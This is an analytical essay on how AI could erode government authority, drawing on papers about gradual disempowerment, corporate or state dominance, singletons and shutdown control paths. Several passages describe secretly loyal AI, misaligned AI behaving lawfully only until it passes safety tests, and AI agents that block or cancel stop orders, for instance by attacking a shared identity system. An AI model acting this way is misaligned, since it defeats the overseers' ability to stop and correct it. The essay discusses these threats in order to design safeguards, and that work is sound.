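Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to measure such changes with social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. They look at which groups are decisive, meaning able to settle a matter by agreeing among themselves. Suppose a new rule needs the approval of any three of five human officials. Ten groups of three could pass it. If AI systems take over two of the posts, only one of those groups is still entirely human. If they take over a third,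 humans can no longer pass a rule without an AI, but the three AIs can pass one without a human. People can also lose influence while holding all five posts if an AI chooses which options reach them.

### Why states might lend more than they can take back

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will hand over too much authority. It argues that people could lose control of their economies, states and cultures even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

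Constitutions and elections matter to how governments treat their citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation. States need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, after four years of needing millions of them in the army.

AI could remove a government's need for its citizens' cooperation. Suppose taxes on wages and on what workers buy provide 80% of a state's revenue. A general strike then threatens most of that revenue. If AI companies' profits provide 80% instead, the same strike threatens only 20%, and the government can wait for the strikers to give up. A government with automated police and drones also has less reason to fear that its soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

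Oil-rich states give some idea of what might happen if governments needed their citizens less. Several Gulf monarchies live largely off oil revenue, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on its taxpayers. Norway still needs its citizens' work, though, and no country has yet been able to do without both its citizens' taxes and their work.

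Competition makes it hard for a state to limit how much it delegates to AI. Imagine two rival states with equal economies. One lets AI make nearly all its economic decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other has people approve the important ones and grows by 5%. After 15 years, the state that delegates more has an economy about twice the size of its rival's and can spend twice as much on its army.

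Governments face the same pressure internally. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), failing to adopt superior AI systems may come to look irresponsible for national security reasons, even though human oversight becomes impractical as operations get faster and harder to understand. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and rationally remove it.

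A cabinet could hand over authority gradually without ever deciding to surrender it. It might approve a system that drafts letters, then one that sorts applications, and a few years later one that decides them. As Moon and Boudreaux point out, no single change appears catastrophic. Approving systems separately can also hide what they can do together. In a model of five AI agents that Sahoo and Shenk analysed by hand, no agent could defeat a lawful stop order alone, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations could. They ran no experiment, so the result shows only what a set of permissions allows in one imagined system. Real agents with such permissions might never use them that way.

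Voters could still try to use the state to protect people's place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be difficult because pressures on one part of society spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying, and AI systems may produce much of what voters read about the subject.

By the end of this process, AI systems would be writing most of the government's orders as well as carrying them out. Nobody would have overruled the government in the strict sense, because none of its orders would have failed. But a cabinet that later wanted something different might find it had no staff who could do it.

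### Speed and human decisions in the Iran war

Military targeting is the clearest current case of a government using AI to act faster than people can comfortably follow. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

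A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had divided them equally and worked around the clock, each team would have had just under half an hour per target. Planners had presumably reviewed many of the targets before the war, so each target may have had more review time on the first day, but they can't have prepared for everything that came up in the following weeks. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate. He expects mistakes as a result and thinks it is getting harder to ensure meaningful human control over what the military strikes.

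On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials confirm American involvement and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so the AI's part in the strike remains unresolved.

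Even if Petraeus is right, human decisions can involve very different amounts of control. An officer with half an hour, current photographs and a colleague whose job is to object has more control than one approving a list. But people also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies what the military already does can speed up that kind of error. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

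By the test above, the United States has delegated targeting but not abdicated it. It still has analysts who know how to choose targets, so it could go back to relying on them, though the work would be slower.

That speed may not have been worth much. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, but nine months into the war Iran was still fighting. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. This is some evidence against the claim that whoever delegates less is at a severe disadvantage against competitors. But a rival that believes in speed may copy the system anyway, and a slower army might do much worse against an enemy with AI this fast.

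### Powers that are costly to use

Officials can keep all their legal powers and still become reluctant to use them. Suppose an AI recommends decisions on 100 applications a day and gets one wrong. A conscientious official reviews them all, catches the mistake, and also rejects four recommendations that were right. The review has raised the ministry's errors from one to four. When the ministry notices, it will reasonably tell the official to interfere less. If the system later begins to make ten mistakes a day, perhaps because the law has changed, the official will be out of the habit of looking for them.

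Not every such step is a loss. Collins, who worries about where the process ends, notes that much research since Paul Meehl's work in 1954 has found that statistical prediction can outperform human judgement in some fields. A ministry that ignored this would harm the people it serves. But Collins also cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none, so adding a human to a machine doesn't reliably combine the strengths of both.

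Fear of blame also encourages officials to defer to the AI. An official who wrongly overrides the system is personally responsible for the mistake, while one who follows its bad advice has done the same as all their colleagues. Ministers are in a similar position on a larger scale. If rejecting the AI's budget means waiting three months for the finance ministry to prepare another, a minister will accept much in it that parliament never asked for.

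Dependence on the supplier also makes AI harder to withdraw. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) reports that in 2021 Palantir's chief technology officer described the company's mission as becoming "the US government's central operating system". Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that as AI becomes part of ordinary government functions, withdrawing it gets harder and the state itself changes. He thinks autonomous AI will partly escape the law because it is not a legal person and sanctions have no effect on it.

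That last claim goes too far. Governments can hold an AI's owners and operators responsible, just as a court can punish a company for failing to maintain a lift even though it can't punish the lift itself. Veitch's point about withdrawal is stronger, because a court order against a supplier does a ministry little good if obeying it would stop the ministry from working.

### Whether people would notice and stop it

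Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the most detailed published criticism of the argument. Davidson accepts that most people might lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would, unless the AI were misaligned. Davidson argues that even if machines did all the work, people would own the machines and receive the income, and if AIs earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AIs were honest, the AIs would warn them well before they lost control, and a group that small, dealing with one another repeatedly, should be able to agree on limits. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

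Jan Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century, when the king had a lot of control over the duties and could spend the money. It still collects in the king's name, but he now has almost no control over the taxes or how the money is spent. Kulveit expects governments' AIs to serve institutions, while the humans nominally in charge approve whatever the AIs propose. If the US government's AIs served the president personally instead, the republic would turn into a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked in response why officials wouldn't foresee their own irrelevance and change the AIs' goals.

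Another participant in that discussion objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way because they had learned from these examples. If so, the history of monarchy looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual decline.

Violence broke the English crown's power in the seventeenth century, and disuse has weakened it a good deal further since. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. The monarch still has that power in law, but nobody expects a king to keep his throne after using it against an elected parliament.

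One of Kulveit's co-authors doubts that leaders would coordinate even if they saw the danger. They would have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and no division is obviously correct. Some might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI takes over.

Davidson's case is fairly convincing about an American president or the head of a leading AI company, who would have the warning and the means to act on it. It is much less convincing about the governments of Portugal or Kenya, which control no leading AI company and could lose their authority whether power went to machines or to a few dozen people abroad.

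The sociological objection is that societies resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have regularly provoked political movements and people often resist when they feel that someone is taking their freedom away. Jedlička therefore expects the path to branch and sometimes reverse. However, he also counts lock-in among the social mechanisms at work, and it might prevent a reversal.

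Others trust ordinary politics to make corrections. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment partly by noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments do sometimes withdraw automated systems. From 2016, Australia used an automated scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, and the scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Claimants and their lawyers challenged it, and in 2020 the government abandoned it and promised refunds.

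The scheme's basic error was to spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year, and anyone with old payslips could check it. A superintelligence's reasons for a decision might be much harder to check. Australia also still had the staff to run its welfare system without the scheme. Suppose instead that a ministry loses a fifth of its remaining human experts every year after it adopts an AI. If elections are held four and eight years after adoption, 41% of the experts will be left at the first and 17% at the second. Voters can revoke the arrangement at either election, but the government will find it far harder to carry out their decision after the second.

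Davidson suggests postponing much of the work on gradual disempowerment, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help. This is reasonable advice for research, but it is riskier for a ministry that is dismissing its experts in the meantime, because the ministry won't get them back in time just by understanding the problem better.

### Handing over on purpose

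Some people would deliberately give an AI authority. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, since humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. An engineer at an AI company gave the writer Ruxandra Teslo a gloomier version of this view. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), the engineer said human authority would disappear after superintelligence arrived, and considered this better than extinction.

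Teslo calls the transfer "Handover". People might be safe and well supported under it but have little influence over public decisions. Teslo objects that people who give up oversight can't know whether the system still serves their interests, and that a permanent transfer could prevent later generations from making their own choices.

A state could get most of the benefits Davidson has in mind by delegating. If an AI makes better decisions than the cabinet, the cabinet can let it decide while keeping the staff and records needed to resume the work. Giving up the staff and records as well would save only what they cost. At 2% of a ministry's budget, they would be cheap insurance against having misjudged the AI. But if keeping people involved halves a country's growth, as in the example of the two rivals, few governments will do it for long. No one has measured which figure is closer to the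 truth.

If a government lends an AI authority that it can recall, a bad government can recall it too. Countries make their central banks independent partly to stop politicians from cutting interest rates before an election, and someone might want to protect a good AI from a future tyrant in the same way. But that protection would also stop an honest government from recalling the AI's authority after discovering a serious fault in it. Nobody has ever run this kind of system, so a serious fault seems at least as likely as a tyrant.

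## Whose rule it would be, and whether it could be legitimate

When an AI blocks a parliament's decisions, the members may not know whose aims it serves. The aims could be its own, or those of the company that built it, a single leader, or a foreign state that uses it to dominate all other states. Officials would see much the same thing in each case: a system that they can't stop and that probably assures them it means well.

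Asking the system who it serves wouldn't help, because an honest system, a secretly loyal one and a misaligned one might all give the same answer. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), warn that someone could build an AI with a secret loyalty. Like a human spy, it might pretend to put the law and society first while advancing the interests of a small group.

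People may also come to rule through an AI without planning to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems before releasing them, distinguishes deliberate coups from cases in which governments come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations. In its example of a deliberate coup, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. They would need very few conspirators, while a traditional coup needs many, any of whom might talk.

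It matters whether the AI or its operator would rule, because a safeguard against one can strengthen the other. Perfect obedience, for example, would remove the danger of a misaligned AI but leave its operator with enormous power. Training the AI to refuse unlawful orders would restrain the operator, but the AI would then have to judge which orders are lawful, and it might wrongly refuse an order to shut down.

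Off switches have a similar limitation. They work against a misaligned AI if the people guarding them want it stopped, but they would not help Portugal if an American president were using the AI against it and the switches were in Virginia.

Rendall and colleagues describe the same problem between states. A country that fears domination by a rival's superintelligence has a reason to build one first, and rushing makes it more likely to neglect safety. It might avoid being ruled by its rival, but both countries could end up ruled by the AI.

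### A company with a few months' lead

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how a company might gain power over governments even if its AI obeyed it perfectly. The argument starts from governments' dependence on AI. Just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars, governments will need AI to repair software flaws as fast as other AI finds them, to spot automated fraud, and perhaps to stop assassins' drones. Eventually every army would depend on AI for protection against other armies' AI.

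This is tolerable while governments have a choice of suppliers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, so one company's AI can guard against another's. But once AI does most AI research, a few months' lead could equal several years of progress at the usual pace. GPT-3, once the best-known language model, made mistakes in simple arithmetic, and about six years later AI found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography.

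With a gap that size, no other company's AI would offer much protection. In Cotra's words, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The leading company could train its AI to be loyal to the chief executive and then sell it to the police and the army. Cotra compares this to having foreign double agents run the whole government. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

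Making weapons in secret would be much harder than selling a disloyal AI, because somebody has to build them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates the scale by asking whether a company could dominate the world economy. After gaining a monopoly on the best AI, the company would have to acquire more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of this capital, so a company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its capital every month. Nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion.

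Forethought, a research organisation, originally expected capital to double about once a year after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought now thinks faster doubling is more plausible if AI first improves itself well beyond human level. It still calls the outcome plausible but unlikely, and possible only if governments don't intervene.

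Governments would probably nationalise AI companies, at least in part. One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than corporate rule. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in June that he had spent six months telling other technology leaders "we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026).

The American government has already shown that it can act quickly. On June 12, 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from the market, and by the end of the month OpenAI was waiting for the government to approve GPT-5.6, as Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The government describes its framework for such models as voluntary, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary "in name only".

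The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects government control to grow in stages. The government would first demand reports and tests, then require permission for some uses, and later move development into secure facilities and take priority in a crisis. It would seize a company outright only if all this failed or a shock made private control seem intolerable. China's government has even less need to own its AI companies because it can already steer them through licences, purchases and access to computing power. It also has a reason not to take them over, since doing so might drive away the best researchers.

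These powers have limits. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the American government cannot impose compulsory licensing without backing from a statute, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. A company with superhuman lawyers could benefit from the delay caused by a court challenge. The withdrawal in June also involved models that Anthropic had already announced. Officials can't withdraw a model they don't know about, and Cotra argues that the dangerous one may never leave the company.

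So the reply is fairly strong for the United States and China, as long as their officials know what the companies have built. It gives other governments little reassurance. If Washington took over the strongest company, Kenya would face an American president who had both that company's AI and an army. Americans would face that president too, which also worried Cotra's reader.

### Who gains from the warnings

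Warnings about superintelligence may themselves give companies more authority. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, noted that the loudest predictions about the technology come from the people building it. He thinks these predictions make them look like reluctant but indispensable guardians, and serve to justify enormous investment, light regulation and leaving decisions to a few people. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". Most importantly, he argues, people who accept that superintelligence is inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it.

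O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board, whose job was to restrain the chief executive, tried to dismiss Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back while the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that investors' interests prevail when they conflict with talk of saving humanity. He also says that too little attention goes to people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs.

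But the danger doesn't depend on who warns of it. If a company that sells a vaccine warns of an epidemic, doctors should check its figures, but they can't tell from its motive whether people are falling ill. Many worried people also have nothing to sell. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, at Monash University, wants researchers to stop any work that might lead to superintelligence. More than 133,000 people have signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for international action to prevent the uncontrolled development of superintelligence. A year after O'Sullivan called the subject speculation, companies' models were finding flaws in the cryptography that states rely on.

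O'Sullivan is more convincing about inevitability. Someone can think that superintelligence would be very dangerous and also that governments could prevent it, and the more dangerous it is, the less sense it makes to leave the decision to its makers. He proposes citizens' assemblies, public ownership of some computing power, proof of safety before deployment, and international limits on the most dangerous research. He says that none of these proposals depends on whether superintelligence arrives. Many people who fear it want the same safety proofs and limits.

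The warnings have also had an effect that O'Sullivan's argument doesn't predict. The Cairo Review observes that the more company leaders compare AI to weapons, the more they strengthen the case for state control. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release partly concedes that someone else should decide whether to release it, and in June 2026 the government made that decision.

### One state above the rest

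A state might use its lead in AI to dominate the others without threatening anybody, by outgrowing them. Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if machines could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more machine workers, which would produce more output. Forethought models this by making an economy's growth rate proportional to its size, so the larger of two economies pulls further ahead. An economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant.

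If two economies of size 60 and 40 don't trade or share technology, and k is set so that they initially grow at 3.3% and 2.2% a year, they reach 120 and 60 after 15 years. After 27 years they reach 600 and 100, so the larger one's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86% without a war.

The United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it instead. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise the American share above half, much as industrialisation raised Britain's. A more serious obstacle is that countries can copy technology more cheaply than they can invent it. To stop them, the US government would have to block American companies from selling abroad, and those companies would fight it. Forethought considers such an effort most likely from a group of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian states, or from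 a small group that had seized power in a coup.

If the leading state is a democracy, its citizens can at least vote its leaders out, but people in other countries would live under a government they had no part in choosing. The United States, for example, has about 4% of the world's people.

### For and against a singleton

An AI, a company or a state that had pulled far enough ahead could become what Bostrom calls a singleton. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It could solve coordination problems that independent states may never solve. For example, it could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and prevent a scramble for space that would waste resources everyone might have shared. If people set one up in advance, it could also stop a small group from gaining a decisive technology and using it against everybody else.

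The main objection is that everyone's future would depend on a single authority. When a single state adopts ruinous policies, other states may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to a better-run neighbour. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other state to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as an example. With good enough surveillance, it might also last for ever, along with its founders' moral mistakes, so one founded in 1750 might still permit slavery today.

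Which side has the better case depends on whether one state's failure spreads to others. Suppose ten states each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster this century, and a world government has the same 10% chance. If the disaster is domestic tyranny, the chance that everybody ends up under it is one in ten billion with ten states and 10% with a world government. If the disaster is the release of an engineered virus that kills people in every country, the chance that it happens is 65% with ten states and 10% with a world government.

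### A benevolent veto

The most attractive singleton would therefore deal only with disasters that spread. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence leaves taxes, schools and criminal law to governments. It intervenes only to disable missiles and tanks when one state orders an attack on another, and to disable the equipment when someone tries to make a virus that could cause a pandemic. Many people would be tempted by this arrangement, and it would be strange not to be, given the harm the twentieth century's wars did.

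Even a veto limited to wars and engineered pandemics would require broad powers. The AI would have to be able to defeat every army and watch every biology laboratory, and only its own restraint would keep it from using these powers for other purposes. It would also have to interpret its own rule. The United Nations Charter already forbids states to attack one another but allows them to defend themselves, so an AI enforcing the Charter would have to decide who had attacked whom.

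A ban on war also favours whoever holds the territory when the ban begins. A ban that began in 1938 would have stopped Germany from invading Poland, but starting it in 1942 would have stopped the Allies from liberating France. A wise AI might have let the Allies land, but then it would be deciding which wars are just, a much greater power than a veto on all of them.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a similar arrangement, in which a superintelligence has a narrow mandate that people can override and must periodically renew. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, expects the mandate to grow. Parliaments that had seen the AI prevent wars would lawfully give it other problems to solve. In an emergency, it might exceed its powers and win approval afterwards. The limits of its task are also vague, since a dispute over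 a river or a tariff can lead to war.

### Whether its good intentions would be enough

Even if the AI kept to its two subjects, republican philosophers would say that it made people less free. ("Republican" here refers to an old tradition of thought about liberty, not the American party.) *Digital Domination* (2025) defends the republican view that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not that person uses it. On the more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but republicans consider him unfree because he needs his master's permission.

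Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this view to superintelligence, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit. A government's power is compatible with freedom if citizens can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow argues that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so even under a friendly one, people would be like the pets of kind owners. They would live at its mercy and have a strong incentive to please it in case it turned against them.

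In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, largely accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts this would be so bad. He argues that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to a perfectly good God, whom nobody could overthrow either, and that many people who value freedom would still be glad if such a God existed. He then imagines a future in which people corrupted by luxury set out to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten them. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them, while a friendly AI without that limit would stop them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although its people are less free. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while someone could still stop them for the right reasons. He adds that parents have, and should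 have, this kind of power over their children.

Luck is right that freedom isn't the only thing that matters. A world with the veto and no wars would be better than one in which a billion people died in a war they were free to start. The republican view may also partly support the veto. Domination comes in degrees, as Pettit accepts, and small countries already have neighbours they could never defeat. The veto would put them under one power that rarely intervened instead of several dangerous ones.

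The comparison with parents is less helpful, because courts can take a child away from a violent parent and children grow up. Luck himself says that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he is not particularly confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

The bigger difficulty is that Luck tells his readers the AI is good, while people living under it could judge it only by its behaviour. An AI that secretly obeyed a company might also prevent wars for fifty years, because wars are bad for business, and so might a misaligned AI that needed the power stations intact. If people can't tell these rulers apart, they need a way to correct one that turns out to be bad, so even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want checks.

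### Consent, accountability and revocation

Good results also don't give a ruler the right to rule. Rost borrows a point from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that expertise doesn't give anyone authority over others. A doctor may know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but still has no right to enforce that diet.

Some philosophers, notably Joseph Raz, think an authority can become legitimate by helping people do what they already have reason to do. Rost considers this the most promising route for a governing AI, but it works only if people can judge the AI's record. Legislators can judge a central bank because they see the inflation figures and have economists to advise them. If the AI stopped a hundred laboratory projects a year, the only way to check whether one of them would have caused a pandemic would be to run it. Better tools might reveal the AI's reasoning,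 but that reasoning might still be too complex for anyone to follow.

States could consent to the veto by treaty, perhaps after referendums. But later generations would not have voted on it, and that consent would mean little if they couldn't withdraw it.

Accountability is even harder to achieve. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides it into making decisions visible, justifying them to a competent body, and facing penalties for bad ones. A central bank that is secretive about its reasoning may still have to answer to a committee, and politicians can replace its governor. Rost argues that with a superintelligence all of these checks fail together, because each depends on overseers who can evaluate what it does.

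One might object that Rost takes these standards from democratic theory, so a ruler far cleverer than its subjects was bound to fail them. Rost replies that some powerful institutions, such as central banks, meet them fairly well. The objection still has some force, because someone who thinks only outcomes matter has no reason to accept the standards, though they would still need to know what the outcomes are.

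A chief executive or a president who ruled through an AI would be better than an AI ruler, at least in that people could understand them and they would eventually die. But their AI might go on enforcing their instructions after their death.

Being able to revoke an AI's authority could make up for some of the other failings, since voters regularly dismiss governments whose policies they don't fully understand. But a bad government could revoke that authority as easily as a good one could, and a state planning a war would want to revoke the veto first. A compromise might let two thirds of the members of the United Nations, 129 of 193, suspend the veto at any time, so that a lone aggressor couldn't. The veto would also lapse every ten years unless two thirds of the members renewed it.

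The compromise works only if the AI stops when they vote. Rost points out that a superintelligence would have to accept a constraint it could overcome. It might do so because it had the right values, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that. Designers might instead find a constraint that holds however clever the system is, but nobody has demonstrated one. Rost also allows that the AI might decide for itself that keeping people's trust was worth accepting the constraint.

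States could avoid the problem by using less capable systems to monitor laboratories and missile sites under a treaty and report their findings to people. These systems would miss things that a superintelligence would catch, and governments would sometimes ignore the reports. But people could understand most of what the systems did, and could turn them off.

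## Checks within a state

A state that relies on AI keeps the final say only if it can still do certain things with the computers inside its borders. Sahoo and Shenk list five: observe, allocate, restrict, terminate and recover. Observing means finding out which AI systems are running, where, and on how much hardware. Allocating means deciding who gets computing power when it is scarce, for example by putting hospitals first. Restricting an AI means leaving it running but cutting off something it uses, such as its internet connection or its access to tax records. Terminating it means stopping it and keeping it stopped, and recovering means getting its work done afterwards with an older system, another supplier or people.

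A government may have some of these abilities without the others. If it can terminate an AI but can't recover afterward, it will hesitate to terminate it. If it can't observe the AI, it won't know when to terminate it.

### Why legal power is not enough

A law can give a minister the power to stop a system, but the system's computers check only whether a command comes from an account they recognise. Even their owner can't give them commands without being able to log in. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's own data centres off from the internet. Nobody was attacking the company, but the failure also disabled many of the tools its engineers used for repairs, so it had to send people to the buildings. Its services were down for about six hours.

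Governments need an independent control path, which lets lawful authorities inspect or stop an AI system and which the system itself cannot block or alter. Sahoo and Shenk interpret "independent" strictly, so a backup that uses the same login system as the AI it is supposed to stop doesn't count, even if a different department runs it.

Suppose the social security minister from the earlier example orders the ministry's claims AI to stop. An engineer logs in through the ministry's identity system, which checks who people are and what they may do, and sends the command to the supplier, whose software shuts the AI down. If the engineer, the identity system and the supplier each do their part 95% of the time, the order works about 86% of the time. The ministry then adds a second route, with another engineer and a data-centre operator who can cut the power. The order now works 94% of the time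 if both engineers log in through the same identity system, and 98% if the second route has its own.

Those figures cover only accidents. An AI that was trying to keep running would target the shared identity system first, because locking both engineers out would block both routes. An AI could also block a stop without intending to keep running. In one of Sahoo and Shenk's scenarios, a cyber-defence agent flags the official who issued the stop as not being on the list of authorised commanders. The flag cancels the order, but the official record still shows the stop as in force.

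For the minister's order to take effect, some of the people who can carry it out need credentials that the ministry's system can't revoke, such as physical keys from another public body. These people shouldn't work for the unit that runs the AI. Somebody other than the supplier must be able to cut the AI off, under a contract signed beforehand. The ministry also needs evidence that doesn't come from the supplier, which could be as simple as a technician reading the electricity meter.

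The AI then has to stay off. Cloud software commonly restarts programs that stop unexpectedly, and suppliers whose pay depends on keeping services available have a financial incentive to use it. The stop order must therefore revoke that software's permission to restart the AI by the time the AI stops. The order must also cover copies running under other names. Sahoo and Shenk propose that the software start only programs whose origin it can confirm. But if the register of approved programs breaks down, harmless programs, such as a hospital's, can't restart either.

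### Dividing the work

Banks don't let the clerk who makes payments also approve them and audit the books. A government can separate duties in the same way, with one office running its AI, a second auditing it and a third able to stop it. A misaligned AI would then have to deceive or win over three offices, and so would a minister who wanted to use the AI illegally. This separation requires extra staff, slows decisions and leads to arguments about who is responsible.

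Dividing approval among offices can also hide a danger. Sahoo and Shenk imagine an emergency in which four offices each approve one extra power for a group of AI agents. No single power lets the agents defeat a stop order, but two of the six possible pairs do. No office would find the problem in its own paperwork, so somebody has to review all four powers together. The offices are also only formally separate if they all use copies of one model to do their work.

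Buying from several suppliers mainly restrains companies. If a supplier threatens to withdraw its AI, or officials suspect the AI of a secret loyalty, the ministry can move the work elsewhere. Switching is much easier if a second supplier already handles, say, a tenth of the claims, though the ministry has to pay for two contracts and train staff on two systems. Having several suppliers does little to restrain a president who can give orders to all of them. It may not help against misaligned AI either because, as Cotra points out, companies will probably train their systems in broadly similar ways.

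The suppliers may not stay equal, and Cotra doubts that a government could keep them equal with any precision. Trying to would also make the race between them closer and leave each company less time to work on safety.

### AI that obeys the law

Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warn that staffing a government with "AI henchmen" would remove this check. A henchman is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that serves the user's interests. It may still obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit to avoid the police.

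O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents that serve their users but refuse to break the law for them. The law would impose duties directly on the agents without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises entities that aren't legal persons. For example, an estate that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax.

The agents wouldn't have to follow every regulation. The core of constitutional and criminal law matters most, and an agent could take some legal risks, as people do. Before a government gave an agent official work, someone would have to show that it follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that the agent must obey the law even when told not to.

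Designing AI to follow the law would restrain a president or a chief executive more reliably than it would restrain a misaligned AI, which might behave lawfully only until it had passed its safety tests. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the law first. The AI would sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake, which would hinder honest governments too.

A government could let the AI refuse orders it thought illegal, except orders to shut down. A court would decide afterwards whether a shutdown had been lawful. A ministry that has kept the ability to recover would lose some days of work from a wrongful shutdown, but the state might lose its authority if the AI wrongly refused to shut down.

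### Selling the models that companies use themselves

Cotra suggests two rules for when one company pulls far ahead. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that made it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise. They would also have to let anyone buy any model they used internally. The army, the auditors and rival companies could then buy AI as good as the leading company's.

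A rule that forced AI companies to sell their models to anyone would force them to sell to criminals and hostile states. Anthropic did the opposite when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. If such a rule had forced OpenAI to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the model would have spread much further. The government could limit sales to vetted buyers, but whoever chose them would gain a good deal of power.

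A company could also comply by not using a new model internally until it was fit to sell. This may be the best argument for the rule, because it would slow down the automated research that turns a few months' lead into an enormous one. But selling the model would not make buyers as powerful as the seller, because a company with a hundred times as many chips as the defence ministry can run a hundred times as many copies. If the model is misaligned, selling it widely also makes the problem worse.

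### Auditors and whistleblowers

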